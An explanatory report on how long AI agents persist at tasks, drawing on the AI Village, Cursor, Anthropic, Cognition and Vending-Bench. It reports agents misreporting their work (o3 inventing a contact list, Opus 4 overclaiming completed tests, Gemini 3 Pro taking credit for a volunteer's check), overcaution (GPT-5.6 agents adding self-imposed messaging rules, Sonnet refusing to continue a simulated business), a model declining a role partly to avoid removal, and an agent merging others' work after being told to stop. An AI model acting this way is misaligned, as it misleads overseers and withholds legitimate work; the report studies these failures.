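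Some of o3's detours started with invented data. When it could not find real information, it would fill in something plausible and later forget that it had made it up. It invented a list of 93 contacts for an event this way. The other agents also believed the list existed, and the group spent more than eight hours searching for it. The organizers eventually removed o3 after months of similar incidents.

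Models from other developers drifted too. In September 2025, the whole group had a week to hold debates, but the agents stopped debating to document supposed software bugs, even though the director repeatedly told them to go back to the debates. They could not reproduce 48% of the bugs they had reported. *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident* (2026), a post by the organizers, names Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 as the most notable cases of goal drift. DeepSeek-V3.2 recruited other agents for its own schemes. In one session in June 2026, it offered the group a series of educational games about 40 times, continuing even after several agents had asked it to stop.

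### Claude models and the newer releases

Claude models were better at sticking to the goal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised most of the roughly $2,000 collected in the first fundraiser, and Claude Opus 4 won the merchandise contest with a profit of $126, against about $40 for its competitors. After 24 weeks, Tekofsky noted in *The AI Village in Numbers* (2025) that Anthropic's models tended to be best at getting things done.

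Still, agents that kept working on a goal did not always achieve it. Opus 4 claimed to have completed more than 50 benchmark tests when it had done only a fraction, and the AI-written timeline repeats the claim as fact. In the 2026 fundraiser, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments on a small blogging platform for AI agents, an audience that was unlikely to donate. The fundraiser brought in $510 in total. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, attributes this mainly to lower interest among human viewers, so the total is weak evidence of how persistent the agents were.

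Claude Sonnet 4.6 also turned down part of an assignment. The agents were building a video game together, and each round had a secret saboteur who was supposed to slip in references to eggs. Sonnet 4.6 refused the role because the others might catch it and vote it off the team, which would stop it from working on the game. It was committed to a slightly different goal from the one the organizers had set.

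The organizers found that three models from the end of 2025 were more persistent or effective than earlier ones:

| Developer | Earlier model in the Village | Later model, as the organizers describe it |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro often despaired and gave up | Gemini 3 Pro continued through setbacks without expressing distress |
| OpenAI | o3 regularly left its goals and invented resources | GPT-5.2 had shown neither failure |
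| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet was reliable, with 8 chess matches and 8 exhibits for a digital museum | Claude Opus 4.5 worked at about twice the pace, with 15 matches and 18 exhibits |

This looks like a change between generations, since all three families improved within months. But the later models joined only in the last weeks of the year, so they had much less time to get stuck. The Claude comparison also measures pace rather than persistence, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had not given up either.

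Some of the older habits returned in a new form. Kozobarich and Horwitz found that Gemini 3 Pro also wrote about its environment as an enemy. When the director explained that the agents were mistaking their own errors for bugs, Gemini 3 Pro asked a human volunteer to reproduce the bugs. The volunteer couldn't, and Gemini 3 Pro then recorded in memory that it had disproved them itself. Both Gemini models blamed their environment for failures, but the newer one seems to have kept working. In January 2026, when the goal was to elect a leader, all the GPT agents drifted into running an infrastructure team for the election, which was closer to the assignment than an unrelated spreadsheet.

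### Waiting for replies, instructions or the end of the day

Agents in the Village have some good reasons to wait. For example, they must submit a message for human approval before contacting a stranger. Agents can also interfere with each other's work. During one session in June 2026, waiting was the most useful thing most of them could do, because several were typing into the same terminal at once and garbling each other's commands. This continued until Claude Opus 4.7 suggested that only one agent keep typing.

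The behavior of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in the first fundraiser is harder to defend. GPT-4o "kept falling asleep", in Tekofsky's words, and GPT-4.1 kept looping. GPT-4.1 replaced GPT-4o after only about two weeks, so the organizers had little time to find out whether GPT-4o's problem would pass.

A year later, the organizers added Kimi K2.6, from Moonshot AI, in the last days of the second fundraiser. Tekofsky thinks it may have picked up all the group's bad habits. It spammed message boards for AI agents, as the others had been doing, and then waited. Because it joined so late, it is hard to tell whether Kimi tends to wait or copied a group that was already running out of ideas.

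GPT-5.4 passed the time more actively in the same fundraiser, monitoring the Village by repeatedly searching its history. Tekofsky likens this to refreshing a mailbox so that nobody assigns you new work. A count of tool calls would not show that the agent was avoiding work.

Gemini 2.5 Pro looped and idled at the same time. AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, an AI-written profile from November 2026, describes how the model responded to obstacles by posting near-identical "I will wait" messages, hundreds in all. In some of them it recognized the problem, including one that read, in part, "The only way out is to act, not talk. I will wait."

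Agents also stop because they believe the work or the day is over. The organizers have seen some check the clock repeatedly and others refuse further tasks because "time is up". AI Digest's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* describes that model as the one most likely to report a victory a little early. Open-ended goals make it easy to claim success too soon and hard to disprove the claim. Failed tests show that a program is unfinished, but there is no comparable test for whether a group has raised as much money as it can.

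More often, the agents seem to run low on ideas. Tekofsky observed that models from late 2025 stayed on task longer than their predecessors, but often became less effective once they had done the most obvious tasks. This is Tekofsky's impression, though researchers have measured declining activity in simulated businesses. The impression fits the fundraiser, where the agents built websites, a promotional video and a quiz, then spent much of their effort advertising to other AIs.

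Excessive caution can have the same effect. In the summer of 2026, the organizers noticed that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models were setting themselves stricter limits on contacting others than their prompts required. One of them, Luna, was supposed to reach out to other AI agents, but it had filled its memory with rules against messaging anyone, which together ruled out most of its job.

### Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same project

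In November 2026, the agents began a census of the world's AI agents, with Claude Fable 5.2 in charge. AI Digest's *Kimi K2.6* reports that Kimi asked for permission before starting any new line of work and answered "standing by" until someone told it to go ahead. Kimi also dropped a planned search of Discord when told to.

The profiles list each agent's five most recent computer sessions, all from the end of the same Friday. Four of Kimi's five session titles are about monitoring, waiting for a decision or standing by. All five of Gemini 2.5 Pro's are about "proactive" reviews of proposed changes to the project's code. The two agents used their time very differently despite having the same goal and nearly the same scaffold, but five sessions each at the end of a working week are far too few to establish a habit.

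Gemini's activity was not necessarily better than Kimi's waiting. Gemini had reviewed changes nobody asked it to review and merged some that belonged to others. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra several times told it to stop, and Gemini promised "disciplined, silent inaction". It then announced that it had received the go-ahead to publish, but the message was for a different agent. On a project with so many agents' work to coordinate, waiting for instructions is partly just doing what the lead asked. Kimi's standby sessions would count as idling only if it had useful work it was already allowed to do.

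### Counting waits, and trying to reduce them

AI Digest publishes activity figures for every agent but does not count waiting separately. The figures below come from its late 2026 profiles, including *Kimi K3* and *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, which cover two more recent models.

| Agent | Active hours | Computer actions per hour | Chat messages per hour | What the profile describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
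| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2,038 | 176 | 21 | Hundreds of "I will wait" messages, then months of writing |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,166 | 169 | 3 | Steady work, with success reported early |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1,045 | 153 | 3 | Constant output, including ten videos in about three days |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1,057 | 116 | 1 | Careful research, and standing by for instructions |
| Kimi K3 | 541 | 43 | Less than 1 | Months of additions to a single forecast |

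These rates don't reliably show how much an agent idles. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the most actions per hour, despite its hundreds of messages about waiting, while Kimi K3 has the fewest and appears to have worked steadily. It arrived with a forecast of 354 claims about the next 20 years and expanded it to 565. Misclicks add actions without getting much done, and a good script can replace many actions. A more useful measure would separate waits that had a reason from those that did not. Researchers could attempt this, since the organizers have given them access to more than a year of transcripts.

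There is also no clear record of a scaffold change that reduced waiting. The closest feature Binksmith describes is a reminder of the current goal in each agent's standing instructions, but it is meant to help agents remember the details. The extra instructions he quotes for Gemini models only tell them to find an element's coordinates before clicking and to make one tool call at a time. The organizers also put the most capable model from each leading developer in one chat room and the rest in another, partly to keep weaker models from distracting the stronger ones. That might reduce waiting, but they report no before-and-after comparison.

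### The week of therapy

At the end of September 2025, the organizers asked the agents to "give each other therapy" for recurring problems. The agents wrote a document called the Mutual-Aid Playbook and nudged one another to stop repeating themselves and to check whether apparent bugs were really their own mistakes.

According to AI Digest's summary, this worked, and the agents coached each other out of loops and "sunk cost traps", where they carried on because of the effort they had already put in. Its best example is Gemini, presumably Gemini 2.5 Pro, which maintained more than 175 minutes of "productive silence". The Village ran for three hours a day at that point, so Gemini said nothing in the chat for almost a full session. That is some progress for an agent that kept posting the same message, but Gemini may also have been idle, as the summary includes nothing about what it produced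 in that time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the summary and had joined the Village that same week, so the therapy was judged by the same model as one of the agents taking part.

The therapy showed little sign of a lasting effect in the following weeks. The next week, when the agents could choose their own goals, they again struggled with what they took to be bugs but were mostly their own mistakes. Later in October, they spent the last day of a project to reduce global poverty on a two-space indentation error. Gemini 2.5 Pro's withdrawal from the chess tournament also came after the therapy. There was no untreated group for comparison, so the agents might have done even worse without the therapy.

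### Nine minutes in June 2026

A second coaching attempt left better evidence. By June 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro had spent weeks convinced that a "hostile, intelligent adversary" was attacking it through its computer. The agents were supposed to be playing text adventure games, but Gemini was documenting the supposed attacks and trying to install Hyphanet, a censorship-resistant network, to publish a manifesto about them.

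On 22 June, the organizers asked every other agent to help Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their message, reproduced in AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026), also told the helpers to stay true to what they thought was logical and real. Fifteen agents turned up. Some suggested playing a game instead, one tried the language of therapy, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 told Gemini bluntly that there was no adversary. Gemini itself planned to dismantle its firewall.

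A simple test, which Gemini had apparently not tried in its weeks of effort, seems to have settled the matter. The other agents persuaded it to fetch a web page from the command line and to simulate installing a program. Both worked, which would have been impossible if an enemy had been blocking the network. Gemini retracted its theory nine minutes into the session and had Hyphanet running the same afternoon.

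AI Village reports that the correction was still in Gemini's memory a week later and that Gemini had started to accept the assigned goals again, but was no better at achieving them. It had gone back to blaming bugs rather than an adversary. According to the November profile, however, the retraction did not hold for long. Neither source gives a count that would settle how long the change lasted, but both report that Gemini's trouble with its tools continued.

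In July, Gemini got a goal that suited it, which was to write a serial for the web. Because its command line was broken, it pasted the chapters into the chat for Claude Opus 4.8 to correct and publish. By mid-October the serial had passed 3,000 chapters. Gemini followed it with a collection of more than 4,400 poems. The work had quality problems, as Gemini rewrote one piece at least 23 times and Claude kept catching duplicate titles. But Gemini, which had earlier given up on a shop and a chess tournament, now hardly stopped. It's unclear whether this was because the new goal needed mostly text and very little clicking, or because Claude patiently corrected and published the work. Either way, this is hard to reconcile with the idea that Gemini 2.5 Pro simply lacks persistence.

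### One copy of each model

Tekofsky calls the Village's results "existence proofs", meaning that they show what an agent can do but not how often it would do it. With a few exceptions, the Village runs one copy of each model, and that copy keeps its memory from goal to goal. A fresh copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro might never have concluded that it was trapped. Running times in the first 24 weeks also ranged from 2 hours to 286, so some agents had far more chances to misbehave than others.

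The organizers caught one example of memory creating a problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed that agents on a social network for AIs were talking to themselves in circles, so it reasonably made a note of the discussions to avoid. When it later shortened its memory, the note became a warning that these threads could cause "context collapse within the simulation". Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes the general process, in which repeated summaries preserve a conclusion but lose the evidence for it. An agent that later refuses to open those threads may look irrational, though it is only following its notes. Memory turned a single odd sentence into a standing rule, although the tendency to dramatize could still be a Gemini trait.

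The agents also influence each other. Kozobarich and Horwitz watched Claude models gradually accept the Geminis' claims about broken software and stop attempting tasks they could have done. Someone who saw only the Claude models that week would have mistaken this for a Claude habit. Other agents also influenced Gemini, which tested its theory only because they got it to.

Nearly all the agents in the Village share the same scaffold, so the scaffold is less of a concern here than on the Pokémon streams, though it suits some agents better than others. xAI's Grok 4 left because it could not work out the format for tool calls, which is almost no evidence about its persistence. The Village also relies heavily on clicking through graphical interfaces, a weakness of early 2025 models, especially Gemini 2.5 Pro.

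The organizers did test a different scaffold for one model, by adding a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 that ran in a version of Claude Code. Over four months, they noticed no major difference in competence between the two copies. In AI Digest's comparison charts, however, the copy in the standard scaffold gave other agents more instructions than it received, while the reverse was true of the copy in Claude Code. The gap is small, and either the scaffold or the copies' separate histories could explain it, but it is still a reason to be careful about generalizing from the habits of a single copy.

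The organizers have also rerun a few goals with a single agent, which was typically about as effective as the whole group. The contest to complete as many games as possible was an exception. In the Village, agents announced which games they were beating, and others switched to those games and scored higher. Without the group chat, agents stuck with whichever game they had found first.

Tekofsky does not break these reruns down by model or say whether any agent quit, so they leave open the most interesting case, Gemini 2.5 Pro's plea for help. One could test this directly by running the merchandise contest with several copies of the model, each with an empty memory and no other agents around, and counting how many write such a plea.

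## Long coding runs and what developers report about stopping early

Coding agents, unlike the agents on the Pokémon streams and in the AI Village, can usually end their own runs and hand the work back to the user, finished or not. Companies that build coding agents have therefore paid close attention to when and why the agents stop. Most of what these companies have published reports engineers' experience rather than experiments, and nearly all of them sell the models or tools they describe.

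### Cursor's week-long browser project

Cursor is a coding tool that lets programmers choose among models from several developers. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) describes how the company kept hundreds of agents working on one project for days or weeks.

In Cursor's first version, all the agents had equal status. Each checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, then claimed a task with a lock so that no other agent could take it. Agents held the locks too long or failed to release them, so twenty agents got through about as much work as two or three. Cursor then dropped the locks, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, staying busy for long periods without making progress.

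The version that worked gave each agent one of three roles. Planners explored the code and wrote tasks, workers each took a task and kept at it until it was done, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Each new cycle started fresh. With this system, the agents spent close to a week building a web browser and wrote over a million lines of code. In another project, they spent more than three weeks replacing the framework behind Cursor's interface. The result passed Cursor's automated checks but needed careful review.

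Lin found GPT-5.2 much better at long coding runs because it followed instructions, stayed focused and implemented things completely. But Claude Opus 4.5 "tends to stop earlier and take shortcuts when convenient".

This comparison is an impression, unlike the running times and line counts, which were measured. Lin doesn't say how many runs each model had, how often each one stopped, or how much work remained when it did. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's technology powered the browser project, and Lin mentions no matching attempt with Claude. Lin also writes that the prompts mattered more than the models or the scaffold, and that keeping agents focused took extensive experimentation. If Cursor developed its prompts mostly with GPT models, they may have suited Opus 4.5 less well. Still, Cursor had used trillions of tokens by then, so its engineers had probably seen more long runs than most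 people who compare models.

Lin's remarks are about particular releases. Lin said, for example, that GPT-5.2 was a better planner than GPT-5.1-Codex, even though OpenAI had trained the latter specifically for coding. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* later quoted Lin's praise of one release but applied it to "OpenAI models" in general.

### Later models on Cursor

A month later, Cursor reported in *Expanding our long-running agents research preview* (2026) that leading models often forget the larger task, lose track of what they are doing, or stop when the work is only partly complete. Cursor's new agents proposed a plan, waited for the user to approve it, and then checked each other's work. Users reported runs of 25 to 52 hours. The resulting code submissions were much larger than those of other agents, but teams accepted them at a similar rate.

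Cursor also built a custom scaffold for each model, so a difference between two models on Cursor may come from their scaffolds.

One customer gave the same bug to Codex 5.3 twice, once in an ordinary local agent and once in Cursor's long-running one. The local agent fixed the bug fairly quickly. The long-running agent went on to look for edge cases, fix similar faults and write tests. The model and prompt were the same, so the scaffold probably caused the difference, although this was only one bug. The local agent didn't necessarily stop too early, since a user who only wanted the fix would have been happy with it.

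In a larger comparison of scaffolds in July 2026, Cursor gave two versions of its agent swarm the 835-page manual for SQLite, a widely used database, and told them to rebuild the program without seeing the original code or the tests. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, after four hours the new version passed 73 to 85% of the tests, depending on the models, while the old one passed 11 to 77%. Every configuration of the new version eventually reached 100%.

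With Grok 4.5, the old swarm kept working, but most of its changes to the code were wasted because they kept conflicting. It submitted about 68,000 in two hours, around 70 times as many as the new swarm, and Cursor had to pause the run. Cursor also found that every mix of models it tried on the new swarm produced similar quality, including mixes in which Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Fable 5 did the planning, so the gap Lin had described in January didn't reappear. But the models were newer, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, did most of the work in the mixed runs. dsebastien adds in *Cursor Agent Swarms* that Cursor tried only some combinations, on a single task with an unusually thorough set of tests.

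Cursor's most detailed comments on Fable 5 appear in Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a profile of Nate Schmidt, who evaluates models at Cursor. Fable set a record of 72.9% on CursorBench, Cursor's own test of how well models handle vague requests, but this score doesn't measure how long a model keeps trying. Schmidt's personal test is more relevant. He asked a Claude Opus model to build a rocket in a space-flight simulator and land it on the moon, then left it running for 12 to 16 hours. The rocket ran out of fuel in orbit, so Opus added fuel, which made the rocket too heavy to leave the atmosphere. Fable first flew a test mission to collect data and landed on the moon within a couple of hours.

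Opus worked far longer than Fable and achieved less. This anecdote covers only one run of each model, and the profile doesn't identify the version of Opus. Schmidt had not yet tried Fable on runs of days or weeks, the length of the runs on which Lin judged Opus 4.5.

### How scaffolds keep an agent working

AI Engineer (2026), summarizing a talk by two Anthropic employees, points out that demonstrations of agents building an application for five or six hours usually don't show the software that keeps the agents running. Most of that software is fairly simple. In *Long-running Agents*, Osmani estimates that a programmer can build a working version in an evening with a short script and a data file.

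Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* starts from the difficulty of making steady progress across many context windows. An agent starting a fresh session may see that much of a half-built application works and declare the project finished. ericfode's *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents* summarizes Anthropic's remedy, which begins by defining "finished" in writing.

An initial agent turns the user's request into a list of features. Maxim AI's *The Discipline Layer* explains that the list for a copy of the claude.ai website had more than 200 entries, all marked as failing so that an agent in a later session could not simply decide that the site was done. The list is in JSON, a structured data format, because Anthropic found that models were less likely to accidentally damage JSON than ordinary text notes. The initial agent also creates a progress file, a script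 that starts the application, and a Git repository to store each saved version of the code.

After that, every session follows the same routine. The agent reads the notes and the Git history, starts the application, and works on one feature. It tests the feature in a browser as a user would, then saves the code and updates the progress file. Stopping there is part of the plan, since the next session can pick up the next feature and the list determines how much work remains.

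OpenAI took a similar approach in a single long session. One of its employees asked GPT-5.3-Codex to build a design tool. The agent ran without interruption for about 25 hours and wrote about 30,000 lines of code, though the finished tool was not ready for real use. It worked from four files: a description of the goal and the checks the work had to pass, a plan divided into milestones, instructions for carrying out the plan, and a log of progress and decisions. After each milestone, the agent ran the checks and had to fix any failures before moving on. The employee credits these files with preventing drift, which may be right, but there was no run without them for comparison.

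A written list doesn't help much if the agent marks unfinished features as complete. In later work, an engineer at Anthropic found that agents tended to praise their own work even when it was mediocre, so the engineer had a separate agent check it. Before each stage, the two agents agreed in writing on what would count as done; one stage had 27 criteria. The checker then clicked through the running application and scored it. If any score was too low, the stage failed and the first agent received a list of faults to fix.

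Early versions of the checker found real faults but then decided they weren't serious and approved the work. The engineer read the logs and rewrote the checker's prompt several times before its judgments seemed reasonable. In one comparison, Opus 4.5 working alone built a game maker whose game did not respond to the controls. The full scaffold cost more than 20 times as much and produced a game that the engineer could play.

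Some developers use a script to restart the agent when it stops early. In a typical version of this method, which Anthropic calls "Ralph Wiggum", the script runs a test each time the agent stops and restarts it if the test fails. As on the Pokémon streams, the length of the run is then almost no evidence of how long the model would keep working on its own. The run ends before the work is done if the test is too easy, and if no honest solution can pass it, the agent may continue until the money runs out or look for a way to cheat.

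Newer models need some of these parts less. With Claude Opus 4.6, the Anthropic engineer no longer had to divide the work into stages, and the model worked coherently on a music program for over two hours. The separate checker was still useful. It found that after hours of work, the agent had left the recording feature unfinished, with a button that switched on and off but recorded nothing.

### Wrapping up near the input limit

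In September 2025, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, noticed an unusual form of early stopping in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it called "context anxiety". According to *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), the model began to summarize its progress and rush to finish when it estimated that its context window was nearly full. It took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete even when it had plenty of room. It consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and its wrong estimates were very precise.

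Cognition told the model at the start of the prompt not to wrap up early, but this wasn't enough, so Cognition repeated the reminder at the end. It got better results by turning on a context window of one million tokens and capping use at 200,000. The model then never came near its limit, and it behaved normally.

This comes close to an experiment, because Cognition capped how much text the model could use while the model apparently behaved as if the limit were much higher. If long input alone had caused the early stopping, raising this apparent limit should not have helped. But Cognition gives no figures, so it isn't clear how often the model stopped early before the change or whether it ever did afterwards.

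Anthropic's own engineers saw the same habit in Sonnet 4.5, so they gave each new session a clean start. Cognition found that Sonnet 4.5 sometimes left out important details when it paraphrased the task in its notes. This could have added to the problem, since an agent working from such notes could finish early without knowing it. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% on a web research test regardless of how much compaction the scaffold allowed, and that later Claude models were better at choosing what to remember.

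An Anthropic engineer wrote that Opus 4.5 had "largely removed" the habit of stopping early, while Anthropic calls it "gone" in that model in the description of its hosted agent service. Neither account gives a rate.

Lin found that Opus 4.5 stopped early on Cursor, which seems to contradict either description, but Lin doesn't connect those stops with the input limit. Opus 4.5 may no longer stop early because of that limit but still do so for other reasons, or Cursor's prompts may have brought out a tendency to stop early that Anthropic's did not.

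Silas Alberti of Cognition describes another reason agents stop early in Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), a second customer profile in the same series. When earlier models investigated a fault in a running system, he says, they would accept the first plausible explanation and stop. He says that before Fable 5, agents could stay on task for a few minutes or perhaps an hour. He reports that one night he asked Fable to keep working until he woke up, and it made real progress for eight hours.

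Alberti's estimate for earlier models is much lower than the runs of more than a day that Cursor's customers had already reported in February. The scaffold may explain the difference, since Cursor's agents had a plan and checked each other. Alberti also told Fable explicitly not to stop, and the profile doesn't report how an older model responded to the same instruction. His story is encouraging about Fable, but it can't show how much of the change came from the model.

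### How long agents work before a person steps in

Most coding agents work for much less than eight hours at a time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long turns last in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when Claude finishes, asks a question, or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest turns have grown. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

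This growth was smooth, without the jumps at each new release that would be expected if better models were the only cause. Anthropic suggests that users were learning to trust the agent and giving it harder work, and that the product itself was improving. The figure fell somewhat after mid-January. By mid-February, the number of users had doubled, and the newcomers may have used Claude differently.

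A turn can end because of the model, the product or the user, and Anthropic's figures help to separate the three:

| Source of the stop | What Anthropic found | Why it doesn't directly measure persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 35% of Claude's own stops offered a choice between approaches, and 12% asked for missing credentials or access | Some questions are necessary, and nobody judged which ones were |
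| Product | By default, users must approve each action | The same model can work longer if the user changes the setting |
| User | New users approve all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced ones in over 40% | Experienced users may also choose harder tasks |

Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. In 17% of interruptions, users stopped Claude because it was slow, stuck or doing too much, so some turns end because the agent has persisted too long. Claude classified the reasons for the interruptions, and Anthropic's staff could not read the conversations because of privacy.

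Claude asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. That could be sensible caution or a habit of handing work back when it gets hard. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may be asking at the wrong moments and that the Plan Mode feature might account for some of the questions. Anthropic also trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. If Opus 4.5 handed control back quickly on Cursor, this training may be part of the reason, though neither company has tested that.

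Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* is an outside study of Claude Code that uses data from companies that work with Jellyfish. The median turn length is one minute, the lowest value the study's method can produce. Only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than 94 minutes. Jellyfish claims that Opus 4.7 extended the longest runs, but its figures are less clear. The longest turns with Opus 4.7 rose above 150 minutes soon after people started using it, then settled near 90, within the 70 to 100 minutes Jellyfish had measured for Opus 4.6. Users trying out the new model may have caused the peak.

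Long turns can also contain very little work, because Jellyfish counts waiting as part of the turn. One agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for automated tests to finish, which may have been the right thing to do. Another checked on something every ten minutes and produced no output.

Deployed agents often face even tighter limits. The Decoder cites a study from late 2025 in which 68% of agents in production took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Such deployments can't show whether an agent would persist for a day.

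### What reports from the companies can establish

Anthropic calls Cursor an "unusually neutral" judge because it supports all the major models. But Cursor also sells long-running agents and has its own models, so it gains when customers believe that agents can work for weeks. Its July test favored a cheap worker model, Cursor's own Composer 2.5. The company's position has also changed since January. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) reports that Cursor and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4.5 together in July. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's maker in August, according to Shah and Kalia. OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it intended to stop supplying Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the end date.

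Lin's comparison came months before that deal, so the purchase can't easily explain the praise for GPT-5.2. The customer profiles of Fable are weaker evidence, because Anthropic chose whom to interview and had a commercial incentive to publish the overnight run that succeeded rather than one that stopped early.

A company's criticism of its own product is easier to believe. Cognition reported Sonnet 4.5's early stopping in the post promoting its new agent built on that model, and Anthropic later confirmed the problem in its own work. Anthropic did have some interest in showing that its next model had improved, but the two companies saw the same behavior in the same release with different scaffolds, and both had to change their software because of it. Even without a measured rate of early stopping, this is good evidence that the problem was real and that a scaffold could reduce it.

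Cursor's judgment of Opus 4.5 is based only on its own experience, and Cursor has not published the underlying records. The browser project shows that agents can keep building for a week when a judge and regular fresh starts keep the work moving, but it doesn't show how long GPT-5.2 would have continued without them.

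## Simulated businesses run for a year

Simulated businesses can provide the counts and controlled comparisons that company reports usually lack. Researchers can give every model the same shop, simulate a year in hours or days, record each action, and rerun the test. The job also has no natural end before the year is over, because there is nearly always another price to change or product to order, so finishing the work can't explain why an agent does nothing for a month.

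### A vending machine and $500

This line of tests began with *Vending-Bench* by Backlund and Petersson (2025), who founded Andon Labs, a company that studies how AI agents run businesses. The agent gets $500 and a simulated vending machine that costs $2 a day to operate. It uses a search engine to look for wholesalers, orders goods by email, and sets prices. A second agent stands in for a human helper who loads the machine and collects the cash. The main agent can call a tool that skips to the next day if there is nothing to do.

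The model sees only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, though it can save notes and look them up later. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and ends early if the agent can't pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. Whenever the model replies without using a tool, the scaffold prompts it to continue its mission. As on the Pokémon streams, a model can therefore stop working but can't end the run.

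Backlund and Petersson ran nine models five times each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But Sonnet sold nothing in at least one of its five runs, and every model, on average, stopped making sales before the run ended.

### From a late delivery to the FBI

Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, began to go wrong when Sonnet assumed that an order had arrived. Suppliers' emails give an expected delivery date, but the goods may come later that day, after the agent has started its morning's work. Sonnet told the helper to stock products that were still on their way, and the helper reported errors. Sonnet could have fixed the problem by waiting for the email that confirms the arrival.

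Sonnet treated the errors as a system failure. It also wrongly believed that the business would end after ten days without sales, when the rule was ten days of unpaid fees. By message 190 it was searching for emergency contacts, and it then wrote to an executive team that did not exist. At message 245 it announced that the business was closing.

The business was still open in the simulation, so the $2 fee kept coming out of the account. Sonnet treated the fee as theft, and at message 359 it reported a "cyber financial crime" to the FBI. When the scaffold prompted it to continue, it refused, saying the business was dead and only crimes were taking place. It responded to further reminders with an imitation of a federal crime database and a notice about the laws of physics. At message 471 it wrote a description of its own silence, and its last reply, at message 1,076, was empty.

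By Sonnet's count, the fees had cost it $24, so it still had $476 and a working machine when it gave up. This is premature abandonment, but the run also shows goal drift, since Sonnet spent more than a hundred messages on complaints before it refused to continue. Each new fee also seemed to confirm what Sonnet already believed, much as each misclick did for Gemini 2.5 Pro in the AI Village.

Other models made the same mistake about deliveries but reacted differently. After failing to find someone who could help, o3-mini began typing its tool calls as ordinary text, which did nothing, and continued for about 1,300 messages. Gemini 1.5 Pro expressed despair because it concluded that it had run out of money, though it still had about half. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, before the goods arrived, and then emailed the supplier every day threatening legal action, with deadlines that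 shrank from 30 days to one second.

Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered after declaring the business a failure at message 245. It produced little of use for hundreds of messages, then started writing a story about a listless agent who checks its inbox, and read its own email in the process. More than 800 messages after giving up, it noticed that the delivery notice was dated after its last attempt to restock. It had the helper try again and made some sales. If the scaffold had ended the run at the first declaration of failure, the run would have counted as a plain case of quitting.

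### Full memory and free rent

A full input window does not seem to explain why these agents broke down. Backlund and Petersson compared the average day on which each model's 30,000-token window filled with the average day on which its sales stopped. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its window filled and o3-mini for 34, whereas Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before its window would normally have filled. Across the nine models, the correlation between the two dates was 0.167, close to no relationship. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents that could see more of their history did worse than agents that could see less.

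So the agents did not simply collapse once the window was full. Memory loss could still have contributed to particular breakdowns, since nine averages are weak evidence about single runs. An agent can lose an important fact at any point after its oldest messages start to disappear.

The rules of the business may also affect how much an agent does. When Backlund and Petersson removed the $2 daily fee for GPT-4o mini, which should have made the job easier, sales did not increase and the model seemed to get stuck skipping from one day to the next. They suggest that the fee had pushed the model to act. The evidence is weak because there were only five runs and their results varied widely, but a model that idles in one simulation may not idle in another with different costs.

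### What a bank balance leaves out

The models in that first test are long out of date. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* runs for a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the money in the account at the end. Epoch AI, a research organization that collects benchmark results, reports that this score is averaged over five runs and that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could make about $63,000.

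No model comes close to that. In late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515, followed by GPT-6 Sol with $14,428, Claude Opus 5 with $11,182, Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937 and Grok 4.7 with $10,537. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 made only $9,235, as Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports. By mid-November, Claude Fable 5.2 had joined the list in 12th place, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026).

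A balance in the thousands is some evidence of persistence, because the machine needs restocking and a model that gave up in its first month could hardly have earned that much. A lower balance is harder to interpret. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending simulation, makes the general point that final outcomes alone show little about why agents succeed or fail.

The Claude results show that many things besides persistence can affect the score. Petersson (2026), in a talk also titled *Vending-Bench*, said that Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 had both earned less than the older Opus 4.7. His team was so surprised that they first suspected a fault in the benchmark. He links Opus 4.8's drop to Anthropic's statement that it had removed a part of training that was meant to develop business skills. Nobody has tested this explanation. If it is right, Opus 4.8 became worse at trading but no quicker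 to give up.

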